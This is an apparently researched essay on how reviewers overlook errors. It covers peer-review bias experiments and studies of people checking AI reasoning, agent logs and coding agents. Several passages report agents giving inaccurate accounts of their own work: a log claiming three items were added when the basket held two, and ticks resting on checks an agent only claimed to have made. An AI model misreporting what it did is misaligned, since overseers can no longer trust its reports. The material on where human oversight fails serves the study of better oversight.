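Reviewers who disliked the results rated the same method lower than reviewers who liked them, and were nearly three times as likely to report the mistake. One reviewer who disliked the results found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin, while one who liked them found "little to criticize". This looks like belief bias in professional reviewers, and it affected both their verdicts and which errors they reported.

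The two bottom rows complicate this. Those reviewers saw equally ambiguous data with different interpretations by the author, and the interpretation had no significant effect on any rating. The data swayed the reviewers, and results are evidence in a way that an author's interpretation of them is not.

Hiding the results did not raise detection overall. Judging by the percentages, 5 of the 14 reviewers who saw no results (36%) reported the mistake, compared with 24 of 53 (45%) across the four groups that saw results. The rate without results fell between the rates for welcome results (3 of 12) and unwelcome ones (10 of 14). The comparison is slightly unfair because reviewers who saw results also saw a table listing 12 children, which gave them a second chance to notice that something was wrong. But losing such clues is also a real disadvantage of hiding part of a paper.

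Taken at face value, these rates mean that hiding results would help only if more than about three in four papers had results the reviewers welcomed. Below that share, reviewers would miss more errors by no longer looking hard at results they dislike than they would newly catch in the other papers. The groups are much too small to estimate the share precisely, but the trade-off should be general. Hiding the answer would probably help reviewers of AI models, because most of the answers they see look right.

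### A larger test with planted errors

In 2010, Emerson, Warme and colleagues published a similar trial with orthopaedic surgeons. They invented a study of 3,308 patients that compared two ways of giving antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. In one version, one treatment led to fewer infections, and in the other there was no difference. Both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places, as Science News' *Journal bias* reported when the team first presented the work. 210 reviewers at two journals took part, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from EASE, an association of science editors.

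Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors out of five, and reviewers of the no-difference version found 0.85. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. They also scored the method section higher in the positive version (8.2) than in the no-difference version (7.5), although the two sections were identical.

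The effect on recommendations came mainly from one of the journals. Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009) reports 98% against 71% at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, but 97% against 90% at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the reviewers worked for both journals, so each journal's reputation may have influenced what they thought its editors wanted. A field experiment at a 2015 psychology conference seems to have found a smaller bias, though Discover magazine notes that the participants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

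"Positive" also means something different here. Mahoney's reviewers presumably saw their own school of thought confirmed or contradicted, but the surgeons had no obvious stake in either antibiotic regimen. Reviewers seem to be less critical of a finding that something works, even without an obvious stake in it.

### Did reviewers read differently or only report differently?

Reviewers have to give reasons for rejecting a paper, but they can accept one without mentioning small errors. The unwelcome result might therefore have changed their verdicts first, and the errors they reported only as a consequence. This can't easily explain the whole difference in Emerson and colleagues' trial, because only about 17 in every 100 reviewers switched from recommending publication to opposing it. If only those 17 had behaved differently, each would have had to report about two and a half more errors, out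 of five. Many reviewers who still recommended the paper must have been more critical of it too.

Reviewers who criticise more are not necessarily better at telling errors from sound work. Every copy in both experiments contained the errors, and neither team reported how often reviewers criticised things that were sound. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′. The lower scores for an identical method suggest that at least part of the effect was a lower threshold for objecting to anything.

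Some extra suspicion of a null result (one that shows no effect) is also reasonable. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, point out that more kinds of mistake can produce a null result than a positive one. A biased comparison can produce either, but a small sample or a noisy measurement mostly hides real effects. Only an author with a positive result can say that it appeared despite the noise. This would justify checking the sample size of a null study first, but not overlooking an impossible division of eight children, and the invented antibiotic trial was large enough to detect a difference.

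These experiments show that knowing the result can change how many errors a reviewer reports, but they are weaker evidence for hiding it. Emerson and colleagues had no group that read the paper without results, and such a group might have found 0.85 errors, 0.41, or something in between.

### How many errors reviewers find anyway

Even the more critical surgeons missed more than four in five errors, and reviewers in other experiments have also usually missed most of them. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses each.

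That experiment also hid the authors' names and affiliations from some reviewers. These reviewers found no more of the paper's weaknesses than the others did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high, so hiding the names seems to have made them more lenient.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Over several months, 607 reviewers were sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. At that rate, even two independent reviewers would together find only about half of the major errors. Machine-checked proofs have shown that referees in mathematics miss errors too.

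More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported its most obvious flaw, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Finding the flaw may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or wanting to reject it may have led them to look for flaws. Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned which results reviewers saw, and their experiment shows that a paper's conclusion can affect the errors reviewers find.

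Training helped a little. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a workshop and others studied a package at home. They found about three major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group. But they also recommended rejection more often, so part of the gain may again be strictness, and six months later there was no clear benefit. The immediate gain was about ten percentage points in the share of planted errors found. Replacing the positive result in the antibiotic paper with a null one raised that share by about nine points. The result's influence is therefore about as large as the immediate gain from training reviewers, though small compared with the number of errors they miss regardless of the result.

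### Reviewing papers without their results

Journals that hide results from reviewers mostly do so to reduce publication bias, not to help find errors. Publication bias can distort the record even if every published study is free of mistakes, and reviewers are only partly responsible for it. Findley and colleagues cite a study of survey experiments whose researchers admitted to abandoning projects that found nothing, so reviewers never saw those projects.

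In 2015 Findley and colleagues, as guest editors of *Comparative Political Studies*, invited papers without results. Researchers could submit either a plan for a study or a finished study with the findings removed. The editors received 19 submissions and accepted three, and neither they nor the reviewers saw any results until well after those decisions.

Reviewers concentrated on whether the theory made sense and whether the question was important, and they had little patience with long lists of vague hypotheses. The editors had expected them to focus on technique. They thought the reviews were good, and suggest that reviewers engaged more with the ideas because they could not nitpick the statistics. Reviewers and authors had much more trouble agreeing on what a null result would mean. Nearly all the submissions were experiments or statistical comparisons of many cases, so the format may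 not suit research that develops its argument while gathering the evidence.

This experience is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether reviewers find errors. Nobody planted errors in the papers, and the editors acknowledge that they did not send the same papers through ordinary review for comparison. Hiding the results also stops reviewers from nitpicking the statistics, but some of those complaints would have been correct. A reviewer without results can criticise a biased way of assigning patients, but not a table that contradicts the text or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (Ansell and Samuels, 2016), a reflection published in the same issue, is subtitled "A Cautionary Note".

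Findley and colleagues discuss a case in which hiding the results might have both helped and hindered reviewers. A 2014 paper reported that conversations with gay canvassers had a large and lasting effect on support for same-sex marriage, and the journal later retracted it over alleged fraud. Findley and colleagues suggest that reviewers without the results might have looked harder at how the researchers had collected the data. But those reviewers would also have missed a warning sign, because the reported effect was far larger than in nearly all earlier research on persuasion. The original reviewers could see the size of the effect, and the paper still passed review.

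A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. Button, Clark and colleagues began one at the journal *BMC Psychology*. According to The Scientist, reviewers in the experimental group would first judge a paper without its results or discussion and then see the rest, which is close to commit-then-reveal. In the early stage, 28% of authors agreed to take part, and acceptance rates and review times were no worse than usual. *The present and future of peer review* warns that volunteers in such trials may not be typical, and authors who agree may be more confident in their methods than those who refuse. The trial was also designed to measure publication bias, so even a clear result would not show whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

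### Judging the plan before there are results

Reviewers can assess a paper with its results removed only if the author finishes and submits it. Registered Reports, a format some journals offer, avoid that problem by having the author submit the question, method and planned analysis before collecting any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check that the author followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they can't reject the paper just because they dislike the result.

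The effect on the published record seems to be large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because many Registered Reports repeat experiments whose results others doubted, but it is still hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

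That finding is also about which results get published. The format helps with errors because reviewers see the plan before the data are collected, so the researchers can still fix a flaw that a reviewer spots. In ordinary review the data are already in, so if the researchers assigned patients badly, the reviewer can only complain or reject the paper. Reviewers of a plan therefore have more reason to check it carefully, and this would be true even if seeing the results had no influence on them.

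### Do reviewers stick to their first score?

Every version of commit-then-reveal risks anchoring reviewers to their first judgement. Reviewers who have written down a low score may defend it even after learning that they were wrong. Conference organisers have some reason to suspect this, since reviewers at NeurIPS 2016, a leading AI conference, changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews after authors replied. But many of the replies may not have deserved a better score.

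In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers would revise their reviews when new information clearly justified it. They asked 108 people, nearly all of them doctoral students in computing-related fields, to review an invented paper online. An animated graph showed the paper's main result. Half the participants saw the full animation, in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw it frozen on the first frame, where the score only reached 2.23. After this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. Blaming the software meant that reviewers had no reason to penalise the author for the weak first version.

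| Average score | Frozen graph, first review | Frozen graph, after revision | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the paper's claims (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The frozen graph had distorted reviewers' scores for the strength of the evidence, but their revised scores fully matched those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start.

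The result for the overall score is less conclusive. The frozen graph had lowered the score by only half a point, and 39 of the 54 reviewers who could revise it didn't change it. Liu and colleagues measured the difference as the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer who saw the working graph from the start gave a higher score than one who did not, where 50% means no difference. It was 59% before revision and 50% afterwards, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 40% to 61%. Because that range includes the original 59%, reviewers may have barely changed the score that matters most for acceptance. The 13 least confident reviewers in the revising group ended up about half a point below their counterparts, which may be a sign of anchoring among unsure reviewers, but the sample is very small.

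This is mildly reassuring for commit-then-reveal, because people who have recorded a judgement can revise it when the new evidence is clear and nobody is to blame for the mistake. But a real reviewer often has to admit to an author, in front of colleagues, that the first reading was careless, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left that pressure out.

The opposite risk is that reviewers give up a sound first judgement too easily. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious other reviewers. But *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023), conducted at the machine-learning conference ICML, found no evidence that reviewers follow one another in discussion. Neither finding shows whether the changes made the scores more accurate, because the papers had no agreed right score.

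## What people catch and miss when they read an AI's reasoning

Peer reviewers tend to report fewer errors in a paper when its result is positive or suits their school of thought. If people read an AI model's reasoning the same way, they are likely to overlook its mistakes when they agree with its answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

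Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The researchers began with reasoning in which they had found no mistakes. They left some of it alone. In the rest they removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or inserted a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Half the verdicts matched the answer in a published set of moral test cases, and half did not. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict, and finally how far they would trust the system. They reported errors at these rates:

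| The reasoning | All participants | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake added | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was right, all the added mistakes were right-answer errors, and people overlooked 45% of the contradictions and 49% of the inventions, compared with 18% and 22% when the verdict was wrong. Readers who agree with an AI's answer are therefore much less reliable at catching mistakes in its reasoning. But among people who saw a right verdict, the kind of mistake made about as much difference as the verdict did.

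People who saw a wrong verdict also reported far more errors in reasoning that had none. For the three kinds of mistake combined, d′ was about 1.6 for right verdicts and 1.1 for wrong ones, while the threshold for reporting an error fell from 0.93 to 0.05. So people were much readier to report errors when the verdict was wrong, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound, much as Trippas and colleagues found with syllogisms.

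The apparent advantage for right verdicts is uncertain. Each cell of the table had only about 100 people, so the 4% is about four people. It is also hard to see how faultless reasoning could reach a wrong moral verdict. The reasoning may have given too little weight to something that matters, in which case some of the 27% had noticed a real fault. If the true false-alarm rate were half that figure, d′ would be about 1.6 for both kinds of verdict. The threshold would still shift, but by less.

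### Which way does the influence run?

Park and colleagues emphasise that people who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error (−0.29). They conclude that people often overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome, but they also acknowledge, correctly, that the results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

A correlation of −0.29 could arise because people who agree stop looking for mistakes, or equally because people who notice a mistake stop agreeing. The second explanation is more likely than usual here because everybody answered the question about errors first, and someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to disagree with the verdict. The correlation also pools people who saw right verdicts with people who saw wrong ones, and a wrong verdict both lowers agreement and raises complaints.

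The experiment contains better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers chose which verdict and which mistake went into each case. Among people who saw a right verdict, average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and 4.62 when it contained a contradiction. The verdict was equally right in both groups, so the bad reasoning must have lowered agreement, as it should. The difference between the two right-hand columns of the table is evidence that the verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. Both effects seem to be present, and −0.29 combines them.

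Even the comparison between columns has a weakness. Reasoning that leads to "morally wrong" has to differ from reasoning that leads to "not morally wrong", so participants in the two columns read different arguments as well as different verdicts. A cleaner test would change only the verdict, or ask people for their own verdict before they see the AI's reasoning.

### Steps that are not there

A removed step was the hardest change for reviewers to notice, whatever the verdict. Suppose the AI model that wrongly applied the supplier's discount to delivery had written only that 5% of £12,400 is £620. The multiplication is correct, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. To catch the mistake, the finance officer would have to think to ask what the discount covers, which the text doesn't mention. Audit reviewers face the same difficulty when the true cause of a strange figure is missing from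 the file.

Some participants who reported no error may have been right by their own standards. People often leave obvious steps out of arguments, and participants were asked about "a factual or logical error", which is an odd way to describe a gap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The 39.4% therefore probably understates how many people would notice an important gap if asked to look for one.

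The researchers also tested AI models. When asked the same general question as people, a model found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. When given a description of the three kinds of mistake, it found 79% of the omissions without raising more false alarms. When told to look for missing premises in particular, it found 90% but flagged half of the sound reasoning, so its d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.3. A short description of the possible mistakes might also help human reviewers, but the experiment did not test this.

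Park and colleagues report that omissions were the most common mistake in the ordinary output of six models, but how often they occur is unclear. One part of the paper reports omissions in 56–68% of the reasoning examined, while another reports mistakes of any kind in only 23% of one model's reasoning.

Tone had a smaller effect. The researchers rewrote the reasoning to sound hedged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident, with phrases such as "it is evident that". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. These rates are too low to be averages for the flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include the sound reasoning too. Confident wording may therefore have made people reluctant to report anything, without making real mistakes harder to see.

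### Arguments for and against the answer

One way to counter a reader's leniency is to show the case against the answer beside the case for it. Palod and colleagues did this in their experiment with exam problems, using a second AI model that wrote up to 250 words for each side and wasn't told whether the answer was right.

The d′ values calculated earlier don't support the paper's claim that only the two-sided format improved discrimination. People who read the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well, but were more lenient. If they had been as strict as the two-sided group and kept the same d′, they would have rejected 54% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, close to the two-sided group's actual 53.1% and 32.3%.

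The paper also states that traces increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with showing the answer alone. But in its table, false trust was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). The paper reports no significance tests, so any of these differences, including the ones that favour the trace, could be due to chance.

The two-sided format showed no clear benefit on problems that participants said they could not solve, where it might be expected to help most. Participants were right on these problems 56.7% of the time with both sides and 58.9% with the trace. On problems they thought they could solve given more time, they were right 64.0% of the time with both sides and 61.7% with the trace. Neither gap is large enough to mean much.

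An example in the paper's appendix suggests why the case against an answer may not help. The AI has solved an integral correctly, and the reasons given against its answer are that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half, or get a sign wrong in the last stage. The AI made none of these mistakes. The list is useful to a reader who can check for each mistake, but for other readers it is a warning that would sound much the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

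Miller recommends a different kind of tool, in which the evidence for and against a diagnosis comes from the patient, such as "The lesion has recently changed colour". But the objection "The sign might be wrong" applies to integrals in general. A fairer test of two-sided explanations would require each objection to be about a specific fault in a particular step, and would then check whether the objections were stronger when the answer was wrong.

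Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This doesn't establish that a convincing trace makes people less careful, because participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation and may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer. Either way, a company can't find out whether explanations help people catch errors by asking them whether the explanations were helpful.

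### Reviewing what an agent did

The texts in those experiments were fairly short. An AI agent that searches websites for ten minutes produces a much longer record, and the agent's mistakes are often choices about where to look or what to assume. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows descriptions and screenshots of its actions as it works.

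In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and then reviewed its work. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser held two items.

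No one could have found that second mistake by reading only the log, however carefully or in whatever order. Four participants concentrated on the final result and largely ignored the log. Another four checked the log only if something in the result seemed unlikely, which works for an absurd total but not for a plausible guess at the price of a child's ticket.

### Showing the process or the requirements

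In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The third display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and ticked off the requirements the agent had met. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

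| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the display that focused most on the process. They caught nine of 23 with it and 15 of 23 with the list of requirements. The list didn't lead to more false alarms, so it doesn't seem merely to have made people stricter. But these numbers are small, and each display had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. People also spent a third longer with the list and consulted the full log more often.

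Participants' explanations support the result better than the percentages do. Half of the participants, when they accepted a wrong answer, said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." These people had looked at the agent's work and approved it because they agreed with the method. Agreeing with the method can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer, just as agreeing with the answer can, but hiding the answer would not prevent it. An agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and then copy the price from the wrong row, and a flowchart of its actions will look the same as if it had copied the right one.

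One participant complained that an agent's citations "force us to think in the same way" as the agent. The list of requirements prompts a reviewer to check whether the answer meets them, and the list of assumptions shows what the agent never established. Participants praised the assumptions in particular, and two used them to find errors. If somebody can produce a good list, it is a partial remedy for the missing steps that Park and colleagues' readers overlooked, but in these studies the researchers wrote the lists by hand.

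Seeing the agent's process is still useful. Participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a check they would have made, and several felt lost when a display gave them requirements without an account of how the agent had proceeded. These participants wanted to know what the agent did. Working out from the text why it did so is much harder, as Levy and colleagues found.

### A better display that made people surer of their mistakes

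The third study combined the best parts of these designs. Reviewers saw the full log with requirements and assumptions beside it, and could click any of them to jump to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the results were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. By calculation from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results and missed 11 with either display. The gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

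The new display may have saved time, since people who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with it, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. But the uncertainty range for this difference includes zero, so the paper's claim that people found errors faster is a little too strong.

The change in confidence is more worrying. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7, and these are the averages for the results they accepted:

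| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary log, people who missed an error were noticeably less confident than people who correctly accepted a result. A firm could have sent hesitant approvals to a second reviewer, and these would have included a good share of the missed errors. With the new display, this difference in confidence disappeared. The evidence is thin, since each figure for wrong results rests on 11 judgements, but if a larger study found the same thing, the loss of this warning sign would be serious.

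Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks beside each requirement. The researchers had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have checked something, it still got a tick. Each tick was in effect a conclusion, so reviewers saw the agent's overall answer along with a column of verdicts on its parts, any of which could be wrong. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident". Listing the requirements but letting reviewers tick the boxes themselves would avoid this, and would resemble the blank audit forms that made junior auditors enter their own ratings.

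The experiment may understate how much a good display can help. Participants could use the browser, and many redid the task themselves. After that, how the screen presented the agent's work hardly mattered. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday life.

### Noticing an error and finding it

Unlike these studies, Lim and colleagues measured whether people could point to the faulty step. The success rate was 95.5% for a plain chain of steps, which looks much more encouraging, and 60.0% when the AI model had answered directly, without being asked to reason step by step.

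Both rates leave out people who missed the error or said they couldn't locate it. Counting everyone who was shown an error, 21 of 24 found the step in a plain chain (88%) and 15 of 26 found it in a direct answer (58%). That gap is still wide, but people noticed that something was wrong in 22 of the 24 faulty chains and 25 of the 26 faulty direct answers. False alarms were rare in both, and the d′ for detection is about 2.8 for the chain and 2.9 for the direct answer. So laying out the steps did not help people notice errors, but it probably helped them say where the errors were.

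A reviewer who can name the faulty step can tell the author what to fix, and a manager can check the objection in a few seconds. But people who find the step don't always identify what is wrong with it. Of the 21 people who found the faulty step in a plain chain, only ten also chose the right description of the mistake from a list that included wrong calculations and wrong assumptions.

The experiment made errors unusually easy to notice. Each participant read all six versions of the same problem, some with an error and some without, and could spot a mistake because one version differed from the others. Reviewers at work rarely have other versions to compare. The problems were also short exercises in arithmetic, logic and looking up facts, where a wrong step is clearly wrong. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a faulty step in a direct answer is awkward, because the answer may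 have hardly any steps.

These conditions probably explain most of the difference from Park and colleagues' participants, who read a single piece of moral reasoning with nothing to compare it to and missed about a third of the contradictions.

Participants' preferences were again a poor guide. They most often chose the format that splits a problem into smaller ones as the best for judging a solution critically (16 of 50 people), but it also produced the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues present this as a warning about following users' preferences. The warning is sensible, but it is based on five false alarms out of 24 for that format and two out of 26 for the plain chain. The mismatch between preference and performance is better supported for the format that sets out a plan and then carries it out. That format received the most votes overall, although people found the faulty step in it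 far less often than in a plain chain.

### What developers read when nobody is testing them

Participants in an experiment read the reasoning because a researcher shows it to them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise the AI agents that write code for them. All but one used agents several times a week, and most had at least seven years' programming experience.

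The developers rarely read the agent's reasoning. Most looked at it while the agent was working only if something prompted them to, such as an unusually long run. Those who did look tended to skim it. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" For these developers, it would make no difference whether the reasoning came before or after the answer.

The developers put more effort into agreeing on a plan with the agent before it started and checking the code afterward. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Many relied on tests, which run the program on sample cases to check whether it behaves correctly. One developer thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

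Relying on tests is often reasonable. A test checks the result independently of the agent's reasoning, so a plausible explanation doesn't affect whether the program passes. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some developers had the agent write the tests too. If the agent has misunderstood what the program is for, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass.

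Developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One working on a large shared system said, "I read every single line," while others let the agent work freely on prototypes. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". He lacked the knowledge to judge what he read, as did the auditing students who listed the weaknesses of a poor method without marking it down.

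Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. The second agent provides a kind of independent second opinion, but both agents may well make the same mistake, just as specialists working separately misread the same skin biopsies.

A sample of 17 people is too small to show how common these habits are, and 12 of them worked for the same company as Dhanorkar and colleagues. They were also describing their own behaviour, and people may claim to review more than they do. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip the reasoning and look only at the result. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to depart from the plan. A developer who helped write that plan has good reason to find the process sensible, as the participants who accepted wrong answers from the flowchart did. The developer may never open the part of the log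 where the agent stopped following the plan.

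## Does withholding the AI's answer help people find its errors?

The developers who skipped their agent's reasoning could usually see its result. Withholding the result until they had formed a view might encourage them to read the reasoning, and researchers have tried withholding AI answers in this way with meals, X-rays and classroom decisions. People usually follow the AI less when they see its answer later, which helps when the AI is wrong but can hurt when it is right. However, nearly all of these experiments withheld the AI's reasons along with its answer. Participants solved a problem and then saw the AI's advice, which is a different task from judging an argument without seeing its conclusion.

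### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Miller classes commit-then-reveal as a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and compulsory pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it.

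When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three slower designs and 49% for people with no AI. Slowing people down therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Over all the meals, however, the slower designs made no difference (57% against 56%). Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that when it was right, people using the slower designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. The slower designs therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, slowing people down improves overall accuracy only if the AI errs more than about one time in five. This is a rough estimate from rounded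 averages, but many AI tools that people use at work err less often than that.

The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another. This weakens the case for commit-then-reveal, because committing to an answer had no clear advantage over waiting through a loading message for half a minute. However, the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest advantage, and committing to an answer leaves a record of what the person thought, which a loading message does not.

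People found the slower designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort. This was true when people chose the whole replacement, but when they picked the ingredient to remove, those who enjoy effort less improved nearly as much (from 9% to 26%) as those who enjoy it more (from 8% to 29%).

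### Radiologists who read first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings, such as a particular abnormality, were present. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the AI's findings and could revise it.

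When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who saw the flag only after their own reading reported it 65% of the time. The difference came almost entirely from minor findings. For findings that would need immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those carefully regardless of what the AI flagged.

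Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, so reading first took no longer. But the radiologists who read first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 verdicts, and only about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. The AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw its answer at once and 90% for those who saw it afterwards, so those who read first were often ignoring good advice. They called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they had reported something the AI had not flagged.

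These radiologists may have been reluctant to reopen a finished reading. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that stopping, reassessing and reaffirming 33 decisions is tiring. A display that showed only the disagreements might have worked better.

### A trial with misleading advice

The recent result most favourable to withholding the AI's answer comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. Half the AI's recommendations agreed with a panel of experts, and the other half were misleading. For example, one scenario described a pupil who rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed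 calling on pupils at random.

Trainees who answered before seeing a misleading recommendation had both the right plan and the right reason in their final answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was sound, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, respectively. Both groups answered each question twice, so answering a second time can't alone explain the difference with misleading recommendations.

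On these figures, answering first would be worthwhile even if the AI were wrong only about 6% of the time. But the one-point loss is very uncertain and could be as large as roughly 12 points. In that case, answering first would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time.

All three experiments report enough data to calculate d′ and the threshold if the AI's answer is treated as the work under review. When a person doesn't adopt the AI's answer, that counts as a hit if the answer was wrong and a false alarm if it was right. The X-ray figures cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree, and the false-alarm figures for the meals come from the estimate above.

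| Task and when the AI's answer appeared | Wrong answers not adopted (hits) | Right answers not adopted (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, at once | 36% | 28% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Meals, after a choice, wait or request | 52% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| X-rays, at once | 62% | 4% | 2.06 | 0.72 |
| X-rays, after a provisional reading | 66% | 6% | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Classrooms, before the first answer | 53% | 34% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
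| Classrooms, after the first answer | 74% | 35% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

In every case, people were more willing to reject the AI's answer when it came later. The laypeople and trainees also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the radiologists did not. This may be because laypeople who see an answer often don't work through the problem, whereas radiologists read the image anyway. That is only a guess, because there were just eight radiologists in one group and 11 in the other.

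d′ could have risen without people getting better at examining the AI's reasons, because a person who has already solved the problem correctly will reject a wrong answer just because it differs from their own. In Yan's study, trainees who answered before seeing misleading advice did about as well as a group with no AI, so answering first seems to have preserved the trainees' existing ability.

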